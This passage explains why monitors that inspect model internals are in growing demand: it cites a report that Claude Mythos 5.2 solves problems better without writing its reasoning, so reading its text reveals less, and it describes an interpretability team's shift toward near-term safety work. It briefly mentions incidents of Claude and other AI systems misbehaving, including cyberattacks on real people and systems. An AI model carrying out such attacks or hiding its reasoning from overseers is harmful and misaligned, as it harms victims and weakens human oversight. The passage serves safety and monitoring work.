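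Demand for such tools is growing because developers can learn less from models' written reasoning than they used to. Lindsey (2026), in *Interpretability team priorities update*, reports that Claude Mythos 5.2 is much better than earlier Claude models at solving problems without writing down its reasoning. If developers catch fewer problems by reading what a model writes, they need monitors that inspect its internal activity more urgently. Anthropic's interpretability team had long aimed at a full account of how neural networks work, but Lindsey writes that over the past year it has turned to research that could help safety work immediately or within 6 to 18 months. The team also investigates incidents in which Claude and other AI systems misbehaved, such as cyberattacks on real people and systems, and these investigations often depend on what a model was "thinking" when it acted.
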